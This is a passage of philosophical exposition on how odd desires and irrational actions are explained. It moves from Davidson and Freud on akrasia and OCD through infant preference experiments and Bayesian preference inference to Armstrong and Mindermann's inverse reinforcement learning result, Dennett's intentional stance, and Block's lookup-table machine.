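Davidson says the man has a reason for each of these actions, but the reason for the third is more doubtful than Davidson allows. A danger in the hedge is a reason to take the branch out, but hardly a reason to put it back where the man had first thought it dangerous. In Freud's version, the man was a patient with obsessional neurosis, and Freud remarked that anyone else would have seen that the branch was more dangerous on the path. Freud took the man's return to be a hostile act, which the man explained to himself by the kind motive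 he'd had when he first moved the branch. So Freud had already suggested that a patient might explain an action with a reason that really belonged to an earlier one.

Davidson is interested in a different fault. Suppose the man agrees, while he is still on the tram, that going back isn't worth the time and trouble, but goes back anyway. Socrates would have said that he can't have thought it better to stay on the tram, because nobody willingly does what he knows to be worse. Davidson calls this the Plato Principle. He contrasts it with the Medea Principle, named after the mother in Greek tragedy who begs her hand not to kill her children. On that principle, people act against their judgement only when an alien force overpowers their will. But then the man wouldn't be going back intentionally, and he plainly is, since he has to find the right stop and remember which hedge it was.

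Davidson's own explanation starts from the point that having reasons on both sides isn't irrational. The man wants to remove a danger and also wants to get home, and he has decided that getting home matters more. He also accepts the general principle that he ought to do whatever he judges best, all things considered. His desire to move the branch affects his action in two ways. It is a reason for going back, though he judges it the weaker one, and it also makes him ignore the principle. He has a motive for ignoring the principle, since this lets him do what he wants, but that motive doesn't make the principle any less correct. For Davidson, the man is irrational because his desire causes something for which it isn't a reason.

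He gives a simpler example of a young man who believes he has well-shaped calves because he would like to have them. The wish causes the belief but is no evidence that it is true. Ruth's fear could be similar. If Gillan and Robbins are right, her urge to wash leads her to believe there is something on her hands. The urge may be evidence that she is afraid, but it isn't evidence that there are germs on her hands.

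Davidson thinks we can explain how a desire causes something without being a reason for it only if we suppose that the mind has parts. This kind of causation isn't mysterious between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my wish makes you want to come in, but it isn't your reason for coming, and you may know nothing about it. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one person. One part of the man's mind contains his judgement that he should go home, with the beliefs and desires that support it. Another contains his intention to move the branch, with its own supporting beliefs and desires. Each part is more consistent than the man as a whole, and the same belief may belong to both.

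Critics have worried that such parts are just little people inside the person. *Defense, dreams and rationality* argues that Freud's account of dreams relies misleadingly on rational agents within the mind. The philosopher John Heil objected to Davidson that a divided mind is implausible if taken literally and isn't needed to explain irrationality. Amen defends Davidson against both objections in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*. Davidson admits that he hasn't explained why a mind divides or how the division leads to a particular action.

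We can accept Davidson's account of where the irrationality lies without accepting his division of the mind into parts. Saying that one part of Ruth wants to wash and another wants supper adds little to saying that she is in conflict. It is more useful to know that she acts on her desire for relief even though she judges that her other reasons outweigh it. We still understand what she sees in washing, but her reasons can't explain why she didn't stop.

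If she goes to the basin purely from habit, her case differs from the others, because Davidson says that blind forces belong to "the category of the non-rational, not the irrational". Someone whose knee jerks isn't acting against her better judgement, even if she would rather keep her leg still.

### Wishes the patient doesn't know about

Freud would have looked for another reason for the hand-washing. Davidson credits him with greatly extending the range of behaviour that we can see as rational, to include forgetting a name and making a slip of the tongue. Compulsions may belong in that range too. Philosophers disagreed in the 1960s about whether psychoanalysts show neurotic behaviour to be rational. Peter Alexander criticized the idea in "Rational Behaviour and Psychoanalytic Explanation" (1962), and Theodore Mischel defended Freudian explanation against him in "Concerning Rational Behaviour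 and Psycho-Analytic Explanation" (1965).

Suppose an analyst tells Ruth she is washing away her guilt about her mother's death. People can act on silly beliefs, so the analyst could be right even if Ruth would laugh at anyone who thought soap removed guilt. A more serious difficulty is that Ruth doesn't know she has this wish or this belief. Boswell would say that they therefore can't be her reason for washing, just as an unconscious motive couldn't have been Dave's reason for kneeling in the road.

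Burwood (1981), in *Reason, Motivation and Behaviour*, argues that both sides generalize too much. Some of what we call unconsciously motivated behaviour, such as a slip of the tongue, is simply caused. In other cases, the person has a motive but acts irrationally, and in a few the person acts quite reasonably. Burwood thinks that someone can act for a reason without being aware of it, but that acting *reasonably* requires some awareness of one's reasons. He also describes people who accept an analyst's explanation but go on acting in the same way, and who still find the belief in question alien.

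If Ruth says after a year of analysis, "Yes, that was what I was trying to do," the analyst may have found her reason. If she accepts the theory only as she might accept a diagnosis of anaemia, it gives a possible cause of her washing but doesn't tell us what she saw in it. We should also ask what else the theory predicts. If Ruth washes out of guilt, she might wash longer after visiting her mother's grave and less after her sister forgives her. If the analyst would have found an unconscious wish whatever Ruth did, "she unconsciously wanted to" is even less informative than "she wanted to", because Ruth can't correct it.

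### When the belief is strange

Some people with OCD lack Ruth's insight, and in about 4 per cent of cases, according to the DSM-5, they hold their obsessive thoughts with delusional conviction. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* describes a woman who believed that a supernatural power put thoughts into her mind, such as the thought that a relative would die if she read a certain book. She worked out complicated counting rituals to appease this power.

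Her belief is far stranger than anything Ruth believes, but she is easier to understand. She wants her relatives to live, as nearly everyone does, and she thinks that counting will protect them. We can explain her counting the way we explained putting the wet telephone in the bowl of rice. Ruth's beliefs are correct, but we have trouble understanding her desire. So a patient who is more out of touch with the world may have a clearer reason for what she does.

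Some philosophers use Davidson's principle of charity to argue that delusions are not beliefs, because they fit too badly with the person's other attitudes and respond too little to evidence. For example, a man may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife, but ignore all evidence that she is the same woman and never ask the police to look for his real wife.

Lisa Bortolotti replied in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that ordinary beliefs often fail in the same ways. People who think they drive better than average ignore their accidents. People who say that all politicians are liars believe what their own candidate promises. We still take them to have these beliefs. Bortolotti argues that if we can attribute irrational beliefs to them, people don't have to be rational to have beliefs, and we can interpret people with delusions too. We need to find enough order in what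 a person thinks and does to explain and predict it, but the person doesn't have to reason well.

Davidson could accept many of these examples, because he held only that irrational beliefs need a largely rational background. The man who thinks an impostor has replaced his wife still believes that wives are people and that his wife lives in his house. But Bortolotti seems to be right that interpreters can understand a great deal about people from patterns that aren't rational at all. Ruth's husband has learned that she washes longer on Mondays, that questions make her start again, and that she means it when she says her hands are clean. He interprets her very well, but that hasn't shown him what good, if any, she sees in the fortieth minute of washing.

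### What the diagnosis leaves open

A doctor who diagnoses Ruth with OCD tells her husband that she isn't washing to annoy him or to avoid his cooking, that she probably can't stop just by deciding to, and that there are treatments that help. But the doctor could make the same diagnosis whether she was washing from fear, for relief, until her hands felt right, or out of habit. She has a reason to wash, though a poor one, in each of these cases except habit.

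To find out which it is, we have to see what the washing responds to. Rawls's grass counter does something far more unusual than washing his hands, but he stops when he has a total he trusts, and he moves his pegs if he finds that he has missed a strip. His actions respond to what he wants and believes, so we don't need a disorder to explain them. Ruth has an ordinary desire for clean hands, but she keeps washing after they are clean, so that desire explains less and less of what she does as the evening goes on. The diagnosis doesn't explain all of her washing either. If she has just cut up a raw chicken, she washes her hands for the same reason as anyone else, and the first minute or so needs no other explanation.

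## A taste for broccoli and how preferences are inferred from choices

Ruth can tell her husband that her hands are clean when he asks, but a one-year-old who wants to give an adult something the adult likes can't ask and has to infer it from what the adult does. This is harder when the adult's tastes seem strange to the child, and psychologists have studied how early children can do it.

### Crackers or broccoli

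To most toddlers, someone who prefers raw broccoli to crackers has an odd desire. *Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997) tested whether infants could recognize such a desire in someone else. The study included 81 infants aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each child could taste Goldfish crackers and raw broccoli from two bowls, and 93 per cent preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods herself. For half the children, she smiled and said "Mmm!" over the crackers and looked disgusted by the broccoli, so her taste matched theirs. For the other half, she did the opposite. She then held out her hand halfway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" The request did not indicate which food she wanted, so the children had to rely on her earlier reactions.

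Among the 18-month-olds who gave her some food, 76 per cent gave her the kind she liked when her taste matched theirs, and 69 per cent did so when it didn't. The 14-month-olds did about as well when her taste matched theirs, at 72 per cent. But when she had shown that she liked broccoli, 87 per cent of them gave her crackers. Six of the 18-month-olds held out a cracker and then took it back, but only when she had shown that she liked crackers. They seem to have known that she wanted the cracker and been unwilling to give it up.

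The result for the 14-month-olds depends on very few children. Sixty-eight per cent of them gave the experimenter nothing, compared with 30 per cent of the 18-month-olds, and only eight 14-month-olds gave her any food in the mismatched condition. Repacholi and Gopnik also divided the 18-month-olds at their median age. In the mismatched condition, half of the younger group chose wrongly, compared with only 8 per cent of the older group.

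Repacholi and Gopnik doubt that the children who gave the experimenter broccoli just wanted to see her smile again, because the children found her look of disgust more interesting than her smile and often laughed at it. They admit that the children may have understood only tastes in food, not desires in general.

Other psychologists accept the result but doubt that the children understood desires as subjective. As Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) describe this view, children under four grasp only a sophisticated kind of objective desirability. A child might think that broccoli is the right thing to give this woman, as hay is the right thing to give a horse, without realizing that the two of them have different attitudes to the same broccoli. Schuenemann (2022) describes a long-standing debate about whether children understand desires before beliefs or come to understand both together.

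The timing isn't settled either. Doan and Denison (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, accept that a change happens between 14 and 18 months and ask whether training can make it happen earlier. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) say that two bodies of evidence suggest conflicting accounts of how children come to understand preferences.

### The woman who used her forehead

A second experiment concerns an odd action rather than an odd taste. In 1988, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had shown 14-month-olds an adult who lit up a box by bending down and touching it with the forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants did the same, although they could have used their hands.

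Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, suspected the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free. They repeated the experiment with two conditions, in both of which the adult pressed a lamp with her forehead. In one, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. In the other, the blanket hung loosely from her shoulders and her hands were free. A week later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen her hands free used their own foreheads, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen her hands occupied.

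These percentages come from groups of 13 and 14 infants. *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001), an earlier report of what seems to be the same experiment, gives 75 and 27 per cent, but the numbers of children it mentions fit the later figures better.

Gergely and colleagues explain the difference by a principle of rational action, under which people choose the most efficient means their situation allows. A woman holding a blanket has a good reason to use her head, but the infants had no such reason because their hands were free. If her hands are free and she still uses her head, doing so must have some advantage, so it's worth trying. The infants in the occupied condition hadn't simply forgotten what she did, since six of the 11 who didn't copy her pointed at her, often smiling or giggling.

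All the infants pressed the lamp with their hands at some point, and nine of the 12 who used their heads had already lit it by hand. Gergely and colleagues suggest that these infants may have been trying to discover why the adult had used her head. If so, the infants were looking for the point of a strange action, like the stranger who asks what the saucer of mud is for.

But Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggest a simpler explanation: the odd sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may have distracted the infants from what she did with her head. They first replicated the original result, with 71 per cent copying in the free condition and 29 per cent in the occupied one. They then let another group get used to the blanket. The adult wrapped herself in it at the start of a five-minute warm-up, and played with the infant by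 kicking a ball. These infants had even more opportunity to see that she couldn't use her hands, so on the rational account few of them should have copied her, but 11 out of 15 (73 per cent) did.

This is strong evidence against the rational account, although the groups were small. The reverse test was less successful. Beisert and colleagues tried to distract infants in the free condition by putting two red smileys on the table, but 53 per cent still used their heads. That rate wasn't significantly different from the rate in either original condition.

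Another explanation is that infants copy movements that match their own. An infant who bends down to a lamp usually leans on the table with both hands, as the adult did when her hands were free. Bekkering, who had worked on the original experiment, proposed this with other researchers in 2011. They found that infants also tended to copy an adult who held a ball in each hand, as long as her hands were resting on the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that these findings have other explanations. Matching postures also does not easily explain why infants who were used to the blanket copied the adult.

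Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found almost no difference between the two conditions. In two studies with 63 children, 46.2 per cent copied the adult when her hands were visible and 45.9 per cent when a blanket covered them. The adult didn't shiver or say that she was cold, which may have made it less clear why she was holding a blanket. They also report that Király and colleagues found rates of 65 and 24 per cent, respectively, in a later replication, but that the effect was much weaker when the adult didn't look at or speak to the child.

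Several laboratories have found that infants copy the adult more when her hands are free, but it is doubtful that this shows infants reasoning about what is rational for her. Psychologists face a problem much like the infants' when they see a child bend down to a lamp, because they have to decide whether she is looking for a hidden advantage or was simply paying attention.

### Working backwards from a choice

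The infants in the broccoli experiment saw the woman's face when she tasted the food, but we often have to judge what people want from their choices alone. Suppose we see a stranger at a party take broccoli from a table that also has crackers. How confident should we be that she prefers broccoli?

The inference from her choice depends on what we believed before she made it. Suppose one stranger in twenty prefers broccoli, so the probability that she does is 0.05 before she chooses. Suppose also that anyone has a 0.9 chance of taking the food they prefer, and otherwise takes the other by accident or on a whim.

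In a group of a thousand strangers, 50 would prefer broccoli, and 45 of these would take it. The other 950 would prefer crackers, but 95 of them would take broccoli anyway. Altogether 140 people would take broccoli, and 45 of them would prefer it. The probability that our stranger prefers broccoli is therefore 45/140, or about 0.32, so she is still more likely to prefer crackers.

If everyone chooses again, we expect 40.5 of the 45 broccoli lovers to take broccoli a second time, but only 9.5 of the 95 cracker lovers. The probability that someone who has chosen broccoli twice is a broccoli lover is therefore 40.5/50, or 0.81. After a third broccoli choice, it is 36.45/37.4, or 0.97.

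This is an example of Bayesian reasoning. We multiply the probability each hypothesis had beforehand by the probability it gives to what we saw, and compare the results. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used the same method in "Action Understanding as Inverse Planning" (2009) to explain how people recognize goals. Someone with a goal plans how to reach it, and an observer can work backwards by asking which goal would make the observed movements a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people short animations of a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several places. People's guesses about where it was going were close to the probabilities their model gave.

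The method also explains why odder desires need more evidence. If we thought that only one person in a thousand would rather have mud than a cracker, then after someone took the mud three times, the probability that they preferred it would be only 0.42, and a preference for crackers would still be slightly more likely. If we had started out certain that nobody preferred mud, no number of choices would change our minds. This may be why the 14-month-olds gave the woman crackers, if they assumed that everyone shared their tastes.

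### When a habit looks like a preference

The stranger at the party might prefer crackers but have a habit of taking broccoli. Perhaps she lived for years with someone who put broccoli on the left side of every table, and she now reaches there while she is talking.

Suppose someone with this habit also takes broccoli nine times out of ten. We think the habit is rarer than a liking for broccoli, so we give it a probability of 0.01 and leave 0.94 for strangers who prefer crackers and have no such habit. The probabilities then change as follows.

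| Times she has taken broccoli | Prefers broccoli | Prefers crackers but has the habit | Prefers crackers, no habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Seeing her choose broccoli repeatedly soon rules out that she is an ordinary cracker lover. But it doesn't help distinguish a preference from a habit, because both hypotheses make every broccoli choice equally likely. A preference was five times as probable as a habit at the start, and it remains so after ten choices or a thousand.

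To tell a preference from a habit, we have to change the situation, for example by swapping the bowls while she is looking away. If she prefers broccoli, she will probably look for it and take it from its new place, but if she has the habit, she will probably reach to the left and take a cracker. Suppose someone with the habit now has only a 0.1 chance of taking broccoli. If she has taken broccoli three times and takes it again after the swap, a preference is 45 times as probable as a habit, and the probability that she prefers broccoli rises to 0.98.

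Her habit might depend on the look of broccoli instead of its position, in which case swapping the bowls wouldn't reveal it. But if we put the broccoli on a high shelf and she fetches a chair to reach it, she probably isn't acting from habit. If she settles for crackers, we learn less, because she might prefer broccoli but not enough to climb for it. Researchers used a similar method to look for habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder when they disconnected the electrodes from one wrist.

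### Any goal can fit any behaviour

This method works only because we assumed that a habit wouldn't make the stranger fetch a chair. Someone could insist that she has a more elaborate habit of finding and climbing on chairs whenever broccoli is out of reach. If we then hid the chairs and she borrowed a ladder, they could say the habit includes that too.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result of this kind. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a computer program to infer what people want from what they do. It divides the explanation of someone's behaviour into a "reward function" and a "planner". The reward function specifies how much she wants each thing, and we can call it her goal. The planner turns that goal into behaviour, and includes all her skill, habits, biases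 and mistakes.

They allow the observer to know the stranger's complete "policy", which is what she would do in every possible situation, so he doesn't need to move any bowls to find out how she would respond. If we call the planner *p*, the goal *R* and the policy *π*, a planner and a goal fit her behaviour when *p*(*R*) = *π*. The question is whether only one pair fits.

For any policy and any goal, there is a planner that produces that policy from that goal, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce the policy we observed. So we can say that the stranger wants crackers, or wants it to rain in Peru, and that her planner would make her take broccoli whatever she wanted, and nothing she did could prove us wrong about her goal.

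For the same reason, Bayesian reasoning can't begin without an assumption about planners. To calculate how probable her choice would be if she preferred crackers, we assumed that people have a 0.9 chance of taking what they prefer. If we had assumed a 0.1 chance instead, three broccoli choices would have raised the probability that she preferred crackers above 0.9999.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

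The natural reply is that nobody should take these planners seriously. Scientists can fit endless strange theories to their data, and they deal with this partly by preferring simple ones, as Occam's razor recommends. Perhaps we should likewise choose the simplest pair of planner and goal that fits what the stranger does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work, because some absurd pairs are among the simplest. They describe three:

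- The stranger wants nothing at all, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless of her goal. She is like Radio Man, but with a bare disposition for every situation.
- At every moment, she wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly good at doing what she wants. This is like wanting in the wide sense.
- At every moment, she wants *not* to do exactly what she does, and she always picks the action she least wants.

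They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a description of the pair. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

1. If a pair fits the stranger's behaviour, we can get her policy from it by applying the planner to the goal. This takes only a short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. We can also build each of the three absurd pairs from her policy with a short instruction. For example, to get the goal of the second pair, we just give one point to whatever she does in each situation and none to anything else.
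3. So the absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy, and no pair that fits can be much simpler than they are.
4. Any sensible pair has a mirror image that is about equally simple. If she loves broccoli and is fairly good at getting what she loves, the mirror image says that she hates broccoli and is equally good at getting what she hates.
5. The sensible pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to say how much of her behaviour comes from her goal and how much from each of her habits and biases.

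Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the fifth step is a conjecture. They support it with examples of how much detail a sensible account would need. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to include how strong the effect was in each case, and why. People also disagree about what is rational, so someone who knew everything about the stranger's behaviour would still have to make many choices about which parts of it were mistakes. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it entirely. Even if the sensible pair were as simple as the absurd ones, Occam's razor would give us no reason to choose it over its mirror image.

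The result also has a technical limit, because a program's length depends on the programming language. We could design a language in which the right pair had the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the short instructions really are short. This seems fair, because we could design the special language only if we already knew which pair was right.

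### What we have to assume

People work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which goals are likely. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption.

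They compare their result with Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because what the stranger wants is a fact about her, whether or not she ought to want it. But deciding which of her actions are mistakes does require a standard that the actions don't provide.

The most common assumption is that people usually do what gets them what they want, and that their mistakes are random. Our figure of 0.9 is a simple version of this. It rules out both the mirror image and the planner that ignores the goal, but it gives the wrong answer when someone makes the same mistake again and again. A program that allowed only for random mistakes would infer from Ruth's forty minutes at the basin that she preferred washing to supper.

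We can improve on this by allowing for particular kinds of mistake, as we did when we added a habit to the table. Some programs infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead. This helps if we have thought of the right biases, but the program will mistake the effects of any bias we left out for a preference.

Knowing how someone reaches a decision may also help us infer their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Going by the odds, her hand will almost certainly win, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which means that they will compare cards. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she is relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals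 lead to the same choice. If we could look inside her head and see that she was calculating from the cards and not from Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain were about the cards.

If Alice were a real person, we would probably watch what she does when she already knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually settle the matter, but only because we already assume a lot about how people behave.

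The 18-month-olds too had to make an assumption, namely that people say "Mmm!" about food they like. Without it, they couldn't have inferred what the woman wanted from the sound, because a planner that ignored her goals could produce that sound as easily as any other behaviour. The assumption holds for most people, and it doesn't require a child to think that anyone acts efficiently.

Even when our assumptions are correct, we may learn what someone wants without learning why she wants it. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) describes Ashwin, who buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. He may think that she loves lilies, or just that she likes being given flowers. Either way, we know his purpose but not why he thought lilies would serve it. If the florist had run out of lilies and he happily bought roses, we would have some evidence that he was thinking of flowers in general.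 Similarly, after three choices we might be almost certain that the stranger prefers broccoli but still not know whether she likes the taste or is avoiding salt. We could find out by offering her unsalted crackers.

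## A chess program's early queen and the intentional stance

When we inferred that the stranger at the party preferred broccoli, we assumed that she usually acts to get what she wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the same assumption works for many things besides people, and that anything it works well enough for really does have beliefs and desires. One of his examples, in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1978), is a chess program with an odd attitude. The designer of a rival program criticized it by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to an opponent, who could usually expect to chase the queen around the board.

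The queen is the most powerful piece in chess, and beginners often bring it out too soon. The opponent can then attack it with less valuable pieces. Each time the queen has to retreat, the opponent has brought another piece into play without losing a turn.

Dennett points out that nothing in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". He doesn't say what produced the early queen moves, but a simple program could make them. It might look one move ahead, score each resulting position, and add a point for every square its queen could then move to. At the start of a game, its own pieces block the queen, so bringing it out raises the score. No line of this program would mention doing anything early, but an opponent could still use the designer's remark to anticipate its early queen moves.

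### Three ways to predict a move

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguishes three "stances" we can take to predict what a chess computer will do. Suppose our invented program is playing White. Each side has advanced the pawn in front of its king by two squares, and White has 29 legal moves.

- From the **physical stance**, we trace the electric currents through the machine and apply the laws of physics. This would give us the next move in principle, but the machine has far too many parts for anyone to do it. We normally use this stance for breakdowns, as when we predict that the computer won't reply because nobody has plugged it in.
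- From the **design stance**, we assume that the machine will work as its designers intended, and follow the program. The queen can now move to four squares. If it went to the square that players call f3, it could then move to 15, which is more than any other move would allow. So unless something else in the scoring outweighs this, the program will move its queen to f3.
- From the **intentional stance**, we treat the program as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It wants to win, it knows where the pieces are, and it thinks it should get its queen out early. We predict that it will move its queen, which leaves four of the 29 moves.

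The third prediction is less exact than the second, but we can make it at once, without seeing the program. Dennett thought that even the designers of the best chess computers of 1971 could no longer predict the machines' moves from their design, and that an opponent's best hope was to ask what a good player would do in the machine's position.

### The desires an agent ought to have

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives a recipe for the intentional stance:

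1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. These will mostly be truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

For people, the third step begins with the desires for survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. Dennett says that mentioning one of these usually stops further "Why?" questions, much as Anscombe's desirability characterizations do.

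Odd desires are difficult for this recipe because it starts from what an agent *ought* to want. Nobody ought to want a saucer of mud, and a chess program ought not to want its queen out on the second move. Without the designer's remark, we would probably have used the recipe to predict that White would bring out a knight, as a strong player would.

Dennett says that we need "special stories" before we can attribute bizarre or harmful desires, just as we do for false beliefs. If a man in a bar wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next stool, we explain this by his true belief that he seems to see one. We could tell a similar story about the program, in which it wants to win, as it should, but wrongly believes that an active queen will help. On this account, the program has chosen the wrong means to its goal, and we understand it as we would understand someone who put a wet telephone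 in rice to dry it.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, says in *Comments on Brainstorms* (1981) that we needn't assume a program will choose the most rational move, as long as attributing some ideas and goals to it makes its moves predictable. If we learn that a program values rooks no more than knights, we can expect it to give up a rook for a knight, which most players would think a bad trade. McCarthy calls his point a quibble, but it matters here because it means we can discover an odd preference and use it to predict what an agent will do, without first showing that the agent ought to have it.

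Dennett's own advice about failed predictions supports a similar conclusion. When an agent surprises us, we should ask whether it lacks some information or weighs its goals differently than we assumed before we doubt that it is rational.

Suppose we watch our program play twenty games against different openings. It brings its queen out early in nearly all of them. When a pawn is in the way, it moves the pawn first. When a knight attacks the queen, the queen moves to another open square instead of returning home. Attributing the odd preference to the program would have let us predict most of these moves, which we would otherwise have to treat as dozens of separate blunders. Our prediction would have been wrong if the queen had gone home.

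An attribution that can't fail in this way is worthless, as Dennett shows with the example of a lectern. We could say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Our prediction will come true, but we already knew the lectern would stay put, and we chose the desire to fit. Someone who gave the chess program a new desire after each move would also be choosing desires to fit behaviour they already knew about.

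We often have better evidence of people's desires because they can tell us what they want. Dennett asks how we could ever attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to someone who couldn't speak. But he also warns that language can make a desire look more specific than it is. A customer who asks for baked beans doesn't want any particular number of beans, though he could name one if the waiter insisted. The man who asks for a saucer of mud may have mentioned the saucer only because the mud needs a container.

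### When to stop looking for a desire

If the program freezes in the middle of a game, we look for a loose connection rather than the program's reason for stopping. The intentional stance and the design stance both assume that the machine is working. Dennett makes the same point about an alarm clock. We can usually predict when it will ring from how it is set, but if we pump it full of liquid helium, we need physics to predict what it will do.

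He would also drop to the design stance when someone's behaviour follows a pattern that the person's beliefs and desires don't predict. His example is an asylum attendant whose patient obsessively does the opposite of what people suggest. The attendant could presumably get the patient to eat by telling him not to, without knowing whether he was hungry. Ruth's husband relied on a similar pattern when he learned that questions made her start washing again.

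McCarthy thinks most lapses of rationality are better described as mistaken beliefs than as faults in the machinery. He notes that Freud's psychology explains people by their beliefs and desires without assuming that they are fully rational. We might say, for instance, that the patient wants to defy the attendant. We could test this by letting him find out that she has been exploiting his contrariness. If he wanted to defy her, he would stop falling for the trick. If he still did the opposite of whatever she said, we could predict his behavior just as well from that pattern alone, without supposing that he wanted to defy her.

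Sometimes neither description fits well. Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. McCarthy says in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. If so, the question "Does it really want that?" may not always have an answer.

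### Patterns with noise in them

Our program sometimes leaves its queen on its starting square, perhaps because moving it would lose a piece. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains how an attribution can be correct even though it gets some of the behaviour wrong.

He printed six pictures, each with 10 rows of 90 dots. In every row, ten black dots alternated with ten white ones, so each picture should have shown five black bars. But he also added random errors, a few in one picture and so many in another that the bars disappeared.

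Sending one of these pictures dot by dot would take 900 bits, one for each dot. We could send the cleanest picture with far fewer by describing the bars and listing the few dots that are wrong. For the ruined picture, the list of wrong dots would be so long that we would save nothing. Dennett concludes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has thought of it.

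To apply this test to the queen, suppose we record, for 200 games, whether it came out within the first six moves. A plain list of answers takes 200 bits. If the answer was yes in 170 games, an efficient code needs only about 122 bits, plus a few to state the proportion. The 30 exceptions make the description longer, but there is still a pattern. If the queen had come out early in only 100 games, at random, the code would have saved nothing.

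Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who finds some order in those errors and bets on a more complicated pattern. Both can get rich, so Dennett sees no need to say only one is right. Similarly, an opponent who expects the program to bring its queen out early and a programmer who counts the squares the queen could reach are both using real patterns. The programmer makes fewer mistakes but does more work.

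Compression can't be the only test of a desire, since a row of black bars can be described briefly but doesn't want anything. The record of a program that always moved its queen on its third turn, whatever its opponent did, could also be described briefly. Our program is different because the shortest way to describe its pawn moves and its queen's retreats is as what a rational agent with a certain aim would do.

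Even so, this is only part of a rational explanation. We can see the point of an active queen, because it threatens more of the opponent's pieces. But nothing in the twenty games suggests that the program sees this point, or any other point in bringing its queen out. Dennett admitted in 1971 that explanations from the intentional stance assume rationality and don't explain it.

### Does a thermostat want warmth?

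A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. From the intentional stance, we can say that the thermostat wants the room to be warm and believes that it isn't. Critics object that if this is enough for having a desire, far too many things have desires.

Dennett accepts the thermostat as an extremely simple case, but he thinks that "it wants warmth" is too strong a description. We could connect the same device to a water tank or a train, and it would control the water level or the speed just as well. Nothing about the device makes its states about heat rather than water. Suppose we let it see whether people are shivering, teach it that Winnipeg is cold in December, and have it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more we add, the harder it becomes to find another job the device could do, and the better our grounds for saying it has beliefs about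 this room and its temperature. Dennett thinks people differ from the thermostat only in degree, though the difference is enormous.

The test from *Real Patterns* gives another reason not to make much of a simple thermostat's "desire". "It wants the room at 20 degrees" is hardly shorter than "it turns the boiler on below 20 degrees", and doesn't help us predict anything more. Talking of desire is useful only when a system can reach the same result in many ways, as a thermostat could if it also bought fuel, and sealed the windows when fuel ran short.

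### A machine that looks up its answers

Block (1981) raises a harder problem in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argues that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ so much inside that one is intelligent and the other isn't.

McCarthy had mentioned the basic idea in passing in 1956. In the thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a woman types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When she replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. She could talk about her childhood or the price of fish, and it would always give a sensible reply. Block says that the machine has no intelligence at all, and that any intelligence she notices belongs to the programmers.

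His argument is about intelligence, but we can extend it to desire. If the machine says it would love a saucer of mud, explains that the smell reminds it of a river, and turns down gravel, it will pass every test we could set in conversation, but it is still hard to believe that anything in the room wants mud.

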